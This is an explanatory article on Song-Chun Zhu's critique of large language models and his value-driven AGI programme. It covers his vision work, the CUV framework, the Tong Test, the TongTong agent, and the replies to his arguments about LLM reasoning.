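# Song-Chun Zhu's critique of large AI models and his programme for value-driven general intelligence

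## From computer vision to "small data, big task" (before 2020)

Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to make machines interpret images. He taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for 18 years, and since 2020 he has directed the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He persistently criticises how most of the AI industry works.

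The industry has put most of its money into large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A main way of improving LLMs has been scaling, which means adding data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and computing power. Zhu doubts that this approach will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the ordinary sense of AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises an interview he gave in early 2025 in *Song-Chun Zhu*. In the interview, he argued that China should not copy the American focus on language models that need large amounts of data, but should try several approaches at once, including modelling human cognition and learning from "small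 data".

His reasons are older than LLMs. He worked them out while trying to get computers to understand photographs.

### Seeing as inference

As an undergraduate at the University of Science and Technology of China in the late 1980s, Zhu wanted to know whether intelligence has a single theory behind it, of the kind physicists hope to find for the forces of nature. The Chinese lecture slides *小时浅谈人工智能* trace his career from that question, with computer vision as the way in and the neuroscientist David Marr as the guide. Marr defined vision as finding out what is where. He conjectured that the brain does it in stages, which Yixin Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, lay out: a primal sketch of edges and textures, then intermediate sketches of surfaces and their depth, then a full three-dimensional scene. (Yixin Zhu was a researcher in Song-Chun Zhu's UCLA laboratory; Song-Chun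 Zhu is the paper's last author.)

Zhu took this programme to Harvard, where he wrote his doctorate under David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had given up algebraic geometry to study vision. Mumford's circle added probability to Marr's approach. If I is the image and W is the scene that caused it, the task is to find the W that makes P(W | I) large. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(I | W) × P(W), where the first term is how well the scene would explain the image and the second is how plausible the scene was to begin with. The second term matters because infinitely many three-dimensional arrangements would produce the same flat picture, and the only way to choose among them is to use prior knowledge of what the world tends to contain.

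That knowledge can be very ordinary. In 2002 Zhu and a student, Feng Han, published a method for recovering three-dimensional layout from a single image, which specialists in geometry thought mathematically impossible. But many things in rooms have standard heights. A chair seat is about 16 inches off the floor, a table about 30, and the top of a door about 80. In a hypothetical photograph where a door is 400 pixels tall, a chair seat at the same distance should be about 80 pixels above the floor. A machine that knows these heights can begin to estimate real measurements from the image.

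Zhu received his doctorate in 1996 and moved to UCLA in 2002, according to his Peking University staff page. In 2003 he shared the Marr Prize, then the highest honour in computer vision, for work on image parsing, which the South China Morning Post describes as decomposing images into visual patterns. Zhu used the word "parsing" in something close to its grammatical sense.

### The And-Or graph

A grammar describes an unlimited number of sentences with a finite set of words and rules. Zhu and Mumford proposed doing the same for images in their monograph *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*. Their central device is the And-Or graph, a diagram with two kinds of branching. An And node represents a thing made of parts that occur together, and an Or node represents a choice of one alternative from several, each with its own probability.

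In an invented example, a cup consists of a body and a handle (an And). The body has one of 3 shapes and the handle one of 4 (two Ors). The graph stores 3 + 4 = 7 parts, which describe 3 × 4 = 12 different cups. If the round body has probability 0.5 and the loop handle 0.2, and the two choices are independent, a round cup with a loop handle has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The saving is small for cups but much larger for complicated objects. An object with ten parts in four versions each needs 40 stored parts and yields 4 to the power of 10, or just over a million, combinations. The learner also has fewer probabilities to estimate. A table of all 12 cups has 11 free probabilities (the twelfth follows, since they sum to 1), while the graph has only 2 for the bodies and 3 for the handles. The learner can therefore use every cup with a loop handle to learn about loop handles on all cups. If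 it has seen the round body only with a loop, and the square body only with a hook, it can still recognise a round cup with a hook on first sight. Zhu's belief that machines could learn from few examples comes from this ability to recombine parts.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the grammar, or the machine has to learn it from pixels that aren't labelled "body" or "handle". If a researcher writes the parts down by hand, the machine needs little data partly because a person has already done the learning. Assuming that parts vary independently is also a simplification. Designers don't put beer-mug handles on espresso cups, and each extra rule about which parts go together reduces the saving. Learning structure automatically is hard in neighbouring fields too. Yixin Zhu and colleagues note that an expert typically provides the structure of a causal network, which is a diagram of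 what affects what, and that programs working from observation alone usually cannot narrow the options beyond a set of equally good candidates.

Zhu had worked with big data before he came to dislike it. In the mid-2000s he founded the Lotus Hill Institute in his home province of Hubei, where full-time staff labelled and outlined the objects in hundreds of thousands of images, one of the earliest such efforts. Around 2010 he turned towards cognitive science and common sense. He also extended the And-Or graph from objects to events and causes. The extended graph represents everything that could be going on in a type of scene, and a "parse graph" is one interpretation of a particular scene, with one option chosen at every Or node.

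### The crow and the parrot

In 2015 Zhu watched a robotics competition near Los Angeles, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, where robots drove cars, opened doors and closed valves in a mock disaster area. He was impressed until he learned that students behind the scenes were perceiving and deciding for the robots. A one-centimetre error could make a robot miss a door handle. He concluded that robots, like the rest of AI, lacked common sense about the physical and social world.

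Zhu made the argument at length in a Chinese essay that circulated widely in 2017. The English version, *AI: The Era of Big Integration* (2019), contrasts a parrot with a crow. The parrot repeats phrases it has heard often enough, without connecting them to anything, and Zhu thought the chatbots of the day did much the same. The crow is a wild carrion crow in Japan, shown in pictures from a study by Yoshiaki Nihei and Hiroyoshi Higuchi. It cannot crack a nut by dropping it from a height, so it leaves the nut in the road for cars to crush, but the food then lies in traffic. The crow notices that cars stop at certain lights, so it moves to a wire above a pedestrian crossing, drops a nut there, waits for a car to crush it and for the lights to change, and then walks out to eat.

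Zhu draws three lessons from the crow: it acts on its own, it doesn't have millions of labelled examples, and its brain runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts, compared with 10 to 25 for a human brain. The crow does show that a physical system can behave flexibly with little power and little individual experience. It doesn't follow that researchers should build one the crow's way, or that a system with a great deal of data and electricity can't behave as flexibly.

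The pictures also don't support the whole story. They show where the crow sat and what it dropped. Zhu infers that it worked out the causal chain from lights to cars to safety, but the photographs would look much the same if it had simply learned that it could eat nuts undisturbed at crossings. Zhu says the crow has no learning cycle, yet in his own telling it makes repeated attempts and learns about traffic by "gentle trial and error".

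Zhu himself raises the objection that evolution could count as big data, since a crow hatches with eyes, wings, hunger and a brain that billions of years of selection have shaped. In the Chinese essay he grants that this objection has some force. He replies that AI research usually concerns itself with the last of three stages, the decades of an individual's learning, which come after evolution and culture. That is a fair description of the field, but it means that "small data" refers to what a learner needs once it already has the right starting equipment. The hard question is then where a machine would get that equipment. Zhu does not claim that the analogy settles every issue about intelligence, and he allows that the parrot kind is commercially useful.

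His slogan comes from this contrast. Most deep learning, he wrote, followed a paradigm of "big data for small tasks", which trains a network on a huge number of examples of one narrow job, such as recognising faces. He wanted "small data for big tasks", in which many tasks, rather than many examples, shape the system. An agent would start with a body that can act and a value function, a measure of which outcomes it prefers. It would then learn correlations by observing and causes by experimenting. Zhu later made the value function central to his agent design, in his U and V systems and the virtual child TongTong.

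He acknowledged a large gap in the idea, which was that nobody in psychology or cognitive science could tell him how many tasks drive a human being or how those tasks relate to one another. Without some answer, "big task" is hard to turn into a specification. His description of the opposing camp is also out of date. Networks that could do only the one job they had been trained for were normal in 2017, but that description doesn't fit modern LLMs.

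### Five things that are not in the pixels

*Dark, Beyond Deep* is the fullest statement of the programme before Zhu left UCLA. Its co-authors include Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who models human thought as Bayesian inference. By Zhu's account, the two had worked for years on giving machine vision a sense of physical stability. The title borrows from cosmology, where visible matter and energy make up about 5% of the universe. Zhu liked to say that pixels likewise supply 5% of our understanding of a scene. Nobody measured that share, and it is best taken as a figure of speech.

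On this view, the rest consists of functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility (FPICU). The paper's running example is a photograph of Zhu's kitchen, with his daughter, a dog, a kettle and a ketchup bottle standing on its cap.

Causality concerns what changes what. A kettle can be full or empty, and a tap can be on or off. The paper calls such changeable states "fluents", a term taken from Newton. Many actions can be understood only through the fluents they change. Opening a door means getting it from closed to open, whether with a hand or a hip, so a program should track the state of the door rather than the movement of the arm. Zhu and a student, Amy Fire, wrote a program that analysed videos of everyday scenes and built a causal model by repeatedly adding the link that best accounted for what the model had missed. Its top-scoring links matched what people judged to be the causes.

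Knowledge of physics lets a viewer rule out impossible readings of an image. In the photograph, the dog seems to hang in mid-air, so a viewer infers that an almost invisible glass table is supporting it. The paper draws here on the Bayesian school of cognitive science, which holds that people have something like a rough video-game physics engine in their heads. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, the model repeatedly simulates a moment of gravity, each time with a new guess at the blocks' uncertain properties. If the tower stays up in 70 runs out of 100 (an invented figure), its stability is 0.7. One such model fitted human judgements in five different experiments.

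Functionality is what things are for. A modern kitchen and a medieval one share hardly any visual features, but people can cook in both, and Zhu thinks this is what makes them kitchens. In one of the paper's experiments, a program watched one person crack a nut with a hammer. Given unfamiliar objects and no hammer, it then chose a wooden table leg and worked out where to grip it and which part should strike the nut. In further trials it ranked household objects and stones as tools for chopping wood, shovelling dirt or painting a wall.

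The paper again uses Bayes' rule to infer intent, this time by working back from a person's actions to their goal with a model of how people plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the girl is equally likely to be thirsty or hungry, and that she would walk to the kettle with probability 0.8 if thirsty and 0.2 if hungry. If she walks to the kettle, the probability that she is thirsty rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Intent also explains why the ketchup bottle is standing on its cap. Somebody put it that way so that gravity would bring down the last of the ketchup.

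Utility is preference, which an observer can infer from choices. If people keep choosing chair a over chair b, then U(a) > U(b). One system used observations of people choosing seats, simulated the forces on 14 parts of the body, and estimated the range of pressure that people find comfortable. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes people choose nearly as well as they can and are not pretending. Someone who always takes the bad chair out of politeness would lead to a wrong estimate. The paper also says that utility in this sense describes how people behave, not how they ought to, which matters a good deal for any proposal to give machines values.

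Accounts differ on how the five fit together. Yixin Zhu and colleagues call causality the foundation of the other four. *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* (2022) uses the same list but puts functionality at the centre. In its account, physics determines whether an object can do its job, causality describes how it does it, intent explains why someone wants it done, and utility measures how well it was done.

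The larger gap is between the slogan and the evidence. The paper promises a single system that does many things with little data, but it reports separate systems, such as one for tools, another for chairs, and another for predicting where people in a courtyard are heading. Several of them learn from very little data, but each has a small task and relies on concepts that researchers chose in advance. The paper doesn't show that these systems would work together. It describes its aim as pointing to neglected paths, not offering the solution.

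### Testing for common sense

Researchers in Zhu's circle built two benchmarks to measure abilities that the neural networks of the time lacked. RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, is modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used human intelligence test. The solver sees a grid of abstract figures with one missing, has to work out the rules that govern the grid, and picks the missing figure from a set of candidates. A program generated each puzzle from a grammar of the kind Zhu had long used, first producing a "sentence" that specified the layout, shapes and rules, then drawing it.

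Most earlier methods for learning relations did only slightly better than guessing. Adding a simple module for reasoning about structure improved the models notably, though people still did better. Zhu's group took this as support for explicit structure. It is some support, but grammar-generated puzzles are close to the best case for a structural method, and the result concerns the networks of 2019.

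OpenLock, from Mark Edmonds and colleagues, is closer to the crow. In a virtual escape room, the player opens a door by pushing or pulling levers in the right order, and must find every order that works. The next room looks different but follows the same hidden causal pattern, and the last has a fourth lever. People came close to the best possible performance and carried what they had learned into the four-lever rooms, even when the pattern changed. The study compared them with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and reward. Most of these did worse after their earlier training than agents that started fresh. Only one algorithm, A2C, benefited from its training, and only under one of the two causal patterns.

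This is good evidence that those agents had memorised rooms without grasping how the locks worked. It is weaker evidence about how much data learning requires, because the human players had a lifetime of experience with doors, switches and levers, while the agents had seen only the game. The objection about the crow's evolution also applies here, in a milder form.

Zhu's preferred test was broader than either benchmark. *Dark, Beyond Deep* proposes testing whether agents in realistic simulated homes that model physics, including liquids and cloth, can do the same job with different objects and then adapt quickly to new jobs. Such a test is expensive to build and staff. Thao and Ngo (2025), in *‘I have to do it’*, report that Zhu returned to China to seek stronger support. In 2020 he took up posts at Peking University and as head of BIGAI, where he could try to build the whole agent at once.

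## Building an agent driven by values (from 2020)

With funding from DARPA's explainable AI programme, Zhu's group at UCLA studied which explanations lead people to trust a robot. The group then worked on robots that decide what needs explaining by modelling what a human partner knows and wants, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.

That work led to the group's research closest to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue people's actual goals. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested whether robots could work out what a person wanted during a task while the person worked out what the robots were trying to do. They did most of the research in California and finished some of the analysis and writing after Zhu had moved to Beijing.

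### The scouts and the commander

Students played a computer game in which a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unexplored map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts have to reach the opposite corner, and on the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold. The commander sees how much each goal matters in this mission, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts, who can't see these percentages, start with an estimate of 25% for each goal and have to improve it using only the commander's answers. The commander can't steer the scouts and knows only what they report about the map.

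In each round every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. The program scores a plan by multiplying how well it serves each goal by that goal's estimated weight, then adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two goals, area explored and speed. Plan A scores 0.9 on area and 0.2 on speed, and plan B scores 0.3 and 0.8. With equal weights, both plans come to 0.55. If the commander picks B, the estimated weights shift towards speed, say to 0.2 for area and 0.8 for speed. Plan A now scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, and plan B scores 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70, so the scouts will propose more routes like B.

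The program calculates how far to shift the weights using a formula for how people choose. If s₁ is the score with a proposal included and s₀ is the score without it, the probability of acceptance is exp(βs₁) / (exp(βs₁) + exp(βs₀)), where β measures how reliably people pick the better option. In the invented example, with β at 5, the probability that the user chooses B over A is 0.5 under the old weights and about 0.86 under the new ones. The program moves the weights in whichever direction makes the commander's real answers more probable.

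A second layer assumes that the commander is trying to teach. Three proposals allow eight combinations of yes and no, and a helpful commander will choose the one that brings the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. So the program also compares the update from the answers it received with the updates that other answers would have caused, and shifts the estimate a little further in the direction that distinguishes the actual update from the others. People reason this way about language. Someone who asks for warm coffee probably doesn't want it hot, or they would have said so. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had already modelled a human who teaches through actions and a robot that interprets them as lessons. In BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), Zhu said the two-way exchange and the real-time speed were the hardest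 part of the work and its main contribution.

To study the other half of the exchange, Yuan and colleagues divided 135 students into three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also read a sentence about the main benefit, such as a route being in the top 1% for saving time. The third was also told about the drawbacks, such as less exploration, and how the scouts' weights were changing. All three groups used the same learning program.

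The researchers compared rankings of the four goals on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and -1 means the reverse order. The scouts' ranking scored 0.2 against the true one with routes alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones, and the last two did not differ reliably. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.5 means that about three in four pairs of goals were in the right order. The scouts' estimates settled about a quarter of the way through the game. The students also guessed the scouts' weights. Those who saw only routes did not improve, but both groups with explanations did, and the group with full explanations did best.

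So explanations made people better teachers, although the way the robots learned had not changed. Yuan and colleagues got this useful result with real people in about 16 rounds of feedback. But three pairs in four is far from full agreement, and trust in the scouts did not differ between the groups. The researchers also did not establish whether better alignment made the team play better. And they excluded 13 students whose alignment scores were outliers, which is debatable when alignment is what the study measured.

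One strength of the design is that the explanations come from the same weights that the scouts use for planning. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers in this area rarely check whether a robot's explanation matches its actual reasoning. This design builds in a connection between the two, which is easy to do because the system represents what people want with only four numbers.

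Those four numbers are also the experiment's main limit. The researchers chose the goals, told the scouts what they were, and left only the weights unknown. The commander could see the correct weights on the screen and had every reason to help. People outside the game change their minds, disagree with one another, sometimes mislead, and can't list everything they care about. A machine that can find the weights of known goals may still be unable to detect a goal that nobody listed.

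### Skills, values and what connects them

The scouts had no goals of their own and depended on the commander for a mission. In Beijing, Zhu set out to build an agent with its own reasons to act.

Zhu first described such an agent as having two parts: a U system, which covers what it can do and the rules it knows, and a V system, which covers what it values. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), with Zhu as last author, adds a cognitive architecture, C. It determines which values matter at the moment, which skills to use and what task to attempt. Like U and V, C develops with experience.

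In their notation, U is a set of skills {u₁, u₂, ..., u_N}, each with parameters that change as the agent learns. V is a set of value dimensions, such as health, comfort and responsibility. Their running example is a hungry agent in a kitchen, which goes through four steps:

1. V_select(V; θ_agent) picks the values that matter now, in this case food. The term θ_agent stands for the agent's character, so a very diligent agent might go on working instead.
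2. U_select(U, V_select, x; θ_U) picks the skills that serve those values in the scene x, such as recognising food, reading a recipe and moving about.
3. PG_Gen(x, U_select; θ_PG) turns the scene into a parse graph, the structured description that Zhu developed for images.
4. PG_PlanGen(x, U_select, V_select; θ_plan) produces a future parse graph, in which the agent has eaten. The path from the present graph to the future one is the task.

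The agent then looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(stateₜ, actionₜ). Here r is the reward at each step t, and γ makes later rewards count for less. This search is ordinary reinforcement learning. CUV differs in that the task comes from the agent's own values, whereas a programmer or user would normally supply it.

An agent's values can also grow. The first level, V₀, contains values that concern only the agent, such as safety and comfort. V₊ adds values that involve other people, such as reputation and responsibility, and V₊₊ adds values that involve the group, such as the rule of law. Zhu and his colleagues expect an agent to move up a level when it has satisfied the one below, or to pick up new values by imitating experienced agents, as children imitate their parents.

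This is a clear way to organise the problem, but most of the equations name parts that someone still has to build. Zhu and his colleagues treat the value that an outcome produces as an unknown function of the parse graph, although a designer would need to know that function most. They also accept almost any trainable function in each position. For the third step they suggest neural networks trained on large labelled datasets, which may be sensible engineering but means that the framework does not require small data. An image classifier counts as a skill in U, and existing reinforcement learning fits inside C. The framework can guide research, but it has room for nearly every existing method, so it is hard to think of an experiment that would count against it.

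The meaning of U also varies. In the CUV paper it stands for "potential functions", meaning capabilities. In *以中国之思想，创世界之科技* (2026), an essay for the People's Daily, Zhu explains U as "utility" and includes scientific models and society's ethical norms. In his earlier list of five things that are not in the pixels, utility meant preference, which now belongs to V. If norms belong to U, something in V still has to make the agent follow them, because an agent can know that people queue for buses and not mind jumping the queue.

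### "Give machines a heart"

Zhu's slogan for this programme is 为机器立心, or "give machines a heart". The word xin (心) means both heart and mind, so a machine with xin would think as well as care. Zhu pairs it with li (理), meaning principle or reason, and identifies V with xin and U with li. In the People's Daily essay he defines the slogan more broadly, as giving AI a complete cognitive architecture and a system of values, so xin also includes C.

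He takes the idea partly from the Confucian school of Wang Yangming, known in English as the "teachings of the heart". Zhu summarises its view as "the reality we see comes from how our minds perceive". This fits his own approach to vision, which he has always treated as interpreting images with prior knowledge. The Confucian phrase 推己及人 (extending one's concern from oneself to others) also matches the order of the value levels, from the self to other people to the group.

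Beyond that order, the philosophy mostly supplies a view about which values a machine should have. In a 2026 brochure, BIGAI describes Chinese values as closer to the ultimate social ethics of human civilisation. Nothing in the mathematics supports this, since Zhu and his colleagues say that θ_agent can represent an individualist culture as well as a collectivist one, and the framework would work the same way with either. The five levels of value in BIGAI's own test draw on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Shalom Schwartz's survey of values, both standard in Western psychology. The technical proposal does not depend on the Confucian framing, which gives the programme a purpose and a way to present itself to the public.

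### The Tong Test

Zhu has three criteria for AGI. It must be able to do an unlimited range of tasks, it must generate tasks for itself, and its own values must drive its actions. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds that AGI must understand causes and have a real or virtual body.

They defend the first criterion by arguing that if 100 tasks do not make a system general, one more won't either, and the same is true of any other number. But this is the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. It shows that the boundary of "general" is vague, not that the number of tasks has to be infinite. The other two criteria go beyond the ordinary meaning of AGI. Most people would call a system AGI if it could do any job a person can do but waited for instructions, yet it would fail Zhu's definition. In his view, LLMs fail it for much the same reason.

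The Tong Test is BIGAI's attempt to turn the criteria into an exam. (Tong, 通, is the first character of the Chinese for "general-purpose".) It takes place in a simulated three-dimensional world with other agents and sometimes people. A task is a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where each φ is a set of acceptable states. For example, φ_initial could be all scenes where a cup is empty, and φ_target all scenes where it is full. Social tasks can involve what another agent believes, such as where it thinks the cup is. The platform can generate endless new tasks by varying the objects, layouts and characters.

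Examiners score an agent on five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and on values, with five levels for each. The ability levels draw on infant development scales and the judgement of AI experts. Cleaning a table, for example, might require vision at level 2, movement and reasoning at level 3, and values at level 2. An agent's score on each dimension is the highest level at which it can complete tasks, so the result is six numbers.

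The examiners test the agent's values without giving it a goal. They might leave a cup on the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it somewhere safer. This tests initiative well but values less well, since a programmer could write a rule for moving cups away from edges. Changing the scene helps, because that rule would be useless with a crying baby or a small child who asks for sharp scissors. Still, Peng and colleagues accept that any real examination has to stop after a limited number of scenes.

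If a candidate lacks one of the abilities, the platform fills the gap with a built-in model, which also makes systems harder to compare. An LLM without a body, for example, would take the test with one supplied by the platform, and its score would depend partly on the quality of that built-in model. Peng and colleagues present the test as a proposal and report no scores for any agent.

### TongTong

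BIGAI's own candidate is TongTong (通通), a virtual girl who looks three or four years old. BIGAI demonstrated the first version publicly in 2024 and calls TongTong the world's first general agent. In a March 2026 interview, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu explained that BIGAI has developed TongTong largely by moving it into bigger worlds. At first its whole world was a tabletop with toys, which it learned to pick up and stack. It then got a room where it could walk and turn somersaults, and later a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, simulated parents and grandparents, and a younger brother called Tian Tian. About a year and a half before the interview, BIGAI sent it to a simulated kindergarten.

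Version 3.0, from March 2026, has a whole town. In one task, TongTong goes back and forth between characters to find out who was responsible for a cat. Zhu describes the three versions as a move from "I" to "we", in which the agent first acts on its own values, then understands other people's and finally forms collective ones. These are the three levels of V in the CUV framework.

It is much harder to find out how TongTong does any of this. BIGAI's brochure describes a system that combines neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic, and that recognises people's intentions so it can offer help. BIGAI also claims there that TongTong learns more efficiently than large data-driven models and is easier to explain, but gives no measurements. The brochure does not specify whether any of the neural networks is a language model, which is an important gap for an agent that BIGAI presents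 as an alternative to LLMs.

Outside researchers have complained about this. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that studies brain-like AI, has a discussion on its forum titled *Guardian article on Song-Chun Zhu*. One participant could find no scientific paper on TongTong and had to rely mostly on press releases. The most specific description they found was that five states guide its behaviour: hunger, boredom, thirst, fatigue and sleepiness. All five belong to the lowest level of V. The participant compared TongTong to a character in the household simulation game *The Sims*, and noted that many recent papers from Zhu's laboratory do use LLMs. Dr Clary, a member of the project, liked the general aim but could not judge the approach because so little information was available. The CUV paper has since made the theory easier to examine, but its definitions apply to agents in general,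 and a reader can't reconstruct TongTong from them.

The claims about TongTong's intelligence have the same weakness. In October 2026 Zhu put its mental level at that of a preschool child. BIGAI, which built the agent, gives an age of five to six in its brochure, citing "extensive comparative testing" that it ran with its own rating standard and test platform. The result may still be correct, but nobody can assess it without the tasks, the scores and the performance of real children on the same tasks. Matching children on selected tasks in a simulation also would not show that TongTong can do the other things a five-year-old can, such as talk about dinosaurs, get dressed and invent a game with a cardboard box.

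The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5 is even harder to trace. *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯* (Guangming Online, 2026), a report on a speech Zhu gave in July 2026, says that TongTong came first in the world in an "authoritative" evaluation and beat GPT-5 and other leading foreign models on six tasks. The report names neither the evaluation nor the organisation that ran it. The Tong Test also produces six scores, but the report does not link it to this evaluation. If the tasks took place in a simulated home, TongTong would have had an advantage because it was developed in one. Without those details, the claim is not usable evidence about which approach works better.

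The best-known English article about TongTong, *AI gets a mind of its own*, is not independent evidence either. It appeared in the journal Science in March 2025, and BIGAI cites it in the brochure as a special report. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, which reprints the text, includes a note that BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence supported the article. The article is useful as a statement of what Zhu thinks, but it relies on BIGAI's authority when it calls TongTong the world's first AGI agent.

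BIGAI is also trying to bring this work into the physical world. Its Tong Brain (通脑) is meant to give robots a common system for understanding a scene, remembering it, making decisions and controlling movement. In the brochure, BIGAI promotes LEO-VL, a model that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes, and UniFP, a method for controlling a robot's force and position together, which won a best paper award at the robotics conference CoRL. The robotics business behind these advertises the world's largest dataset of 3D scenes, so at least this part of the programme uses big data.

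## The case against large language models, and the replies (from 2023)

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Zhu argued that LLMs would not lead to AGI. In July 2026 he told the news outlet Tencent Technology that LLMs had improved at writing, conversation and using tools, but that an essential gap still separated them from general intelligence. The models changed greatly between those dates, and some of his arguments have held up much better than others.

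### Words without a world

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A brain floats in a vat while a supercomputer feeds it signals that perfectly imitate ordinary life. Putnam argued that if the brain said it was in a vat, its word "vat" wouldn't mean what ours does, because it has never had any contact with a real one. Ma and colleagues think an LLM is in the same position, because it has only learned which words tend to follow which.

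Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. If someone tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, every definition leads to more Chinese words and never to a thing. To illustrate the problem, Ma and colleagues started a conversation between two GPT-4 sessions with the remark "It is hot today". The sessions recommended sunscreen and ice cream, then thanked each other repeatedly. But this was one conversation with no purpose, between two systems that OpenAI had trained to be polite. People who have felt hot weather can also repeat pleasantries when they struggle to end a phone call, so the repetition is weak evidence that the models lack grounding.

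A bigger problem with the analogy is that the brain in the vat can still think well. It can do algebra and notice contradictions. Putnam's argument is about what the brain's words refer to, not how well it thinks. So even if LLMs are brains in vats, they could still be generally intelligent.

The remedy Ma and colleagues propose is also odd. They want agents to learn in a realistic "Tong-verse", a simulated world where the agents can handle objects and feel the results. TongTong, a simulated girl, lives in such a world, and when she handles a simulated cup, her situation is rather close to that of Putnam's brain in a vat. Zhu could reply that the cup need not be physical as long as the agent can act and see what happens. That is a better position, but it also applies to an LLM that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again.

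The paper's best point is about action. Ma and colleagues take it from Wang Yangming, who held that people who know but do not act do not yet know. A baby can't learn what a cup is from its shape alone, since bowls and dustbins are also round containers. The baby learns by drinking from the cup and feeling its weight and the heat of its contents.

Their best evidence comes from a psychology experiment with a machine that lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", sit on it. If objects A and B light it up together, watching won't reveal which one is the blicket, but trying A alone might. People who chose informative trials were better at identifying blickets. In a computer version, LLM-based methods did no better than random choice. This was a fair criticism of the LLMs of the time, which learned mostly from text people had written and were poor at running their own experiments.

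### Pattern matching and proof

Ma and colleagues also collected test results to show that LLMs had memorised exam material without learning to reason. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and the 99th on a verbal test for graduate school. But on fill-in-the-blank maths questions from China's college entrance exam, it got only 11% right, or 16% when it wrote out its reasoning, while the human average was 73%. It also guessed the right answer to a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad but gave an invalid proof.

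In another experiment, which Zhu co-wrote, the researchers took logic puzzles and replaced the words with symbols, so that "the bear likes the dog" became "e4 likes e5". The logic was the same, so a system that reasons by form alone should have done equally well. Ma and colleagues report that performance fell almost to chance. That was true of ChatGPT, which went from 66% to 53% on deduction, where guessing gives 50%. But their own table shows GPT-4 falling only from 79% to 69%. GPT-4 relied partly on the meanings of words, but it had also learned some logic that worked without them. (People find abstract logic puzzles harder too.)

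Ma and colleagues concluded from results like these that an LLM's output is confined within its training data. Zhu made a similar claim in remarks translated by Hannas, Chang and colleagues in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025). He listed a lack of causal and mathematical reasoning among the reasons LLMs could not lead to AGI.

The claim about mathematics has turned out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving thousands of other notoriously difficult problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes this result and several others. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture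 for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

Zhu compares LLMs to a student who has seen piles of exam papers in advance. This is a reasonable worry about exams, but it doesn't apply to open problems, which have no known answers to memorise. LLMs have found proofs that specialists had failed to find, and if that counts as "pattern matching", the phrase no longer describes a limit. Zhu also said in July that a model that can talk and call a few tools is far from general intelligence. That understates the abilities of current agents built on LLMs, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

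Mathematics and programming do have unusually clear feedback. A proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it, and a program passes its tests or fails. Feedback is less clear in most other activities, so success in these fields doesn't show that an LLM could run a kitchen or settle an argument between neighbours. But it is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can't reason.

### The limits of architecture

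Another of Zhu's arguments does not depend on any particular test. In the July interview he said that animals have different cognitive architectures, and that no amount of data or training will give an animal abilities beyond what its architecture allows. More lessons would not teach a dog algebra, for example. He thinks LLMs have a similar limit because they lack a stable model of the world, a mechanism for handling cause and effect, and a system of goals and values.

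Zhu is right that every learning system has limits, but they are hard to find. In 2023 long multiplication looked like one of them, since Ma and colleagues cited research in which accuracy fell almost to zero as the numbers got longer. Small errors add up quickly in a long calculation. For illustration, suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

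But this limit depends on how people use the model. If the model can check its work and correct nine out of ten errors, each step is right 99.8% of the time, and the chance of a perfect calculation rises to 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. If it can use a calculator for the arithmetic, the problem largely disappears.

In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues compared such repairs to a game of whack-a-mole, arguing that LLMs still had no core "reasoning engine". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of LLMs, sees more value in the repairs. Wallstreetcn's *“AI空头”思考* (2026) reports a conversation in which he said that AI systems are now improving because of code interpreters and "harnesses", the software that organises a model's work. He traces both to symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming with explicit rules.

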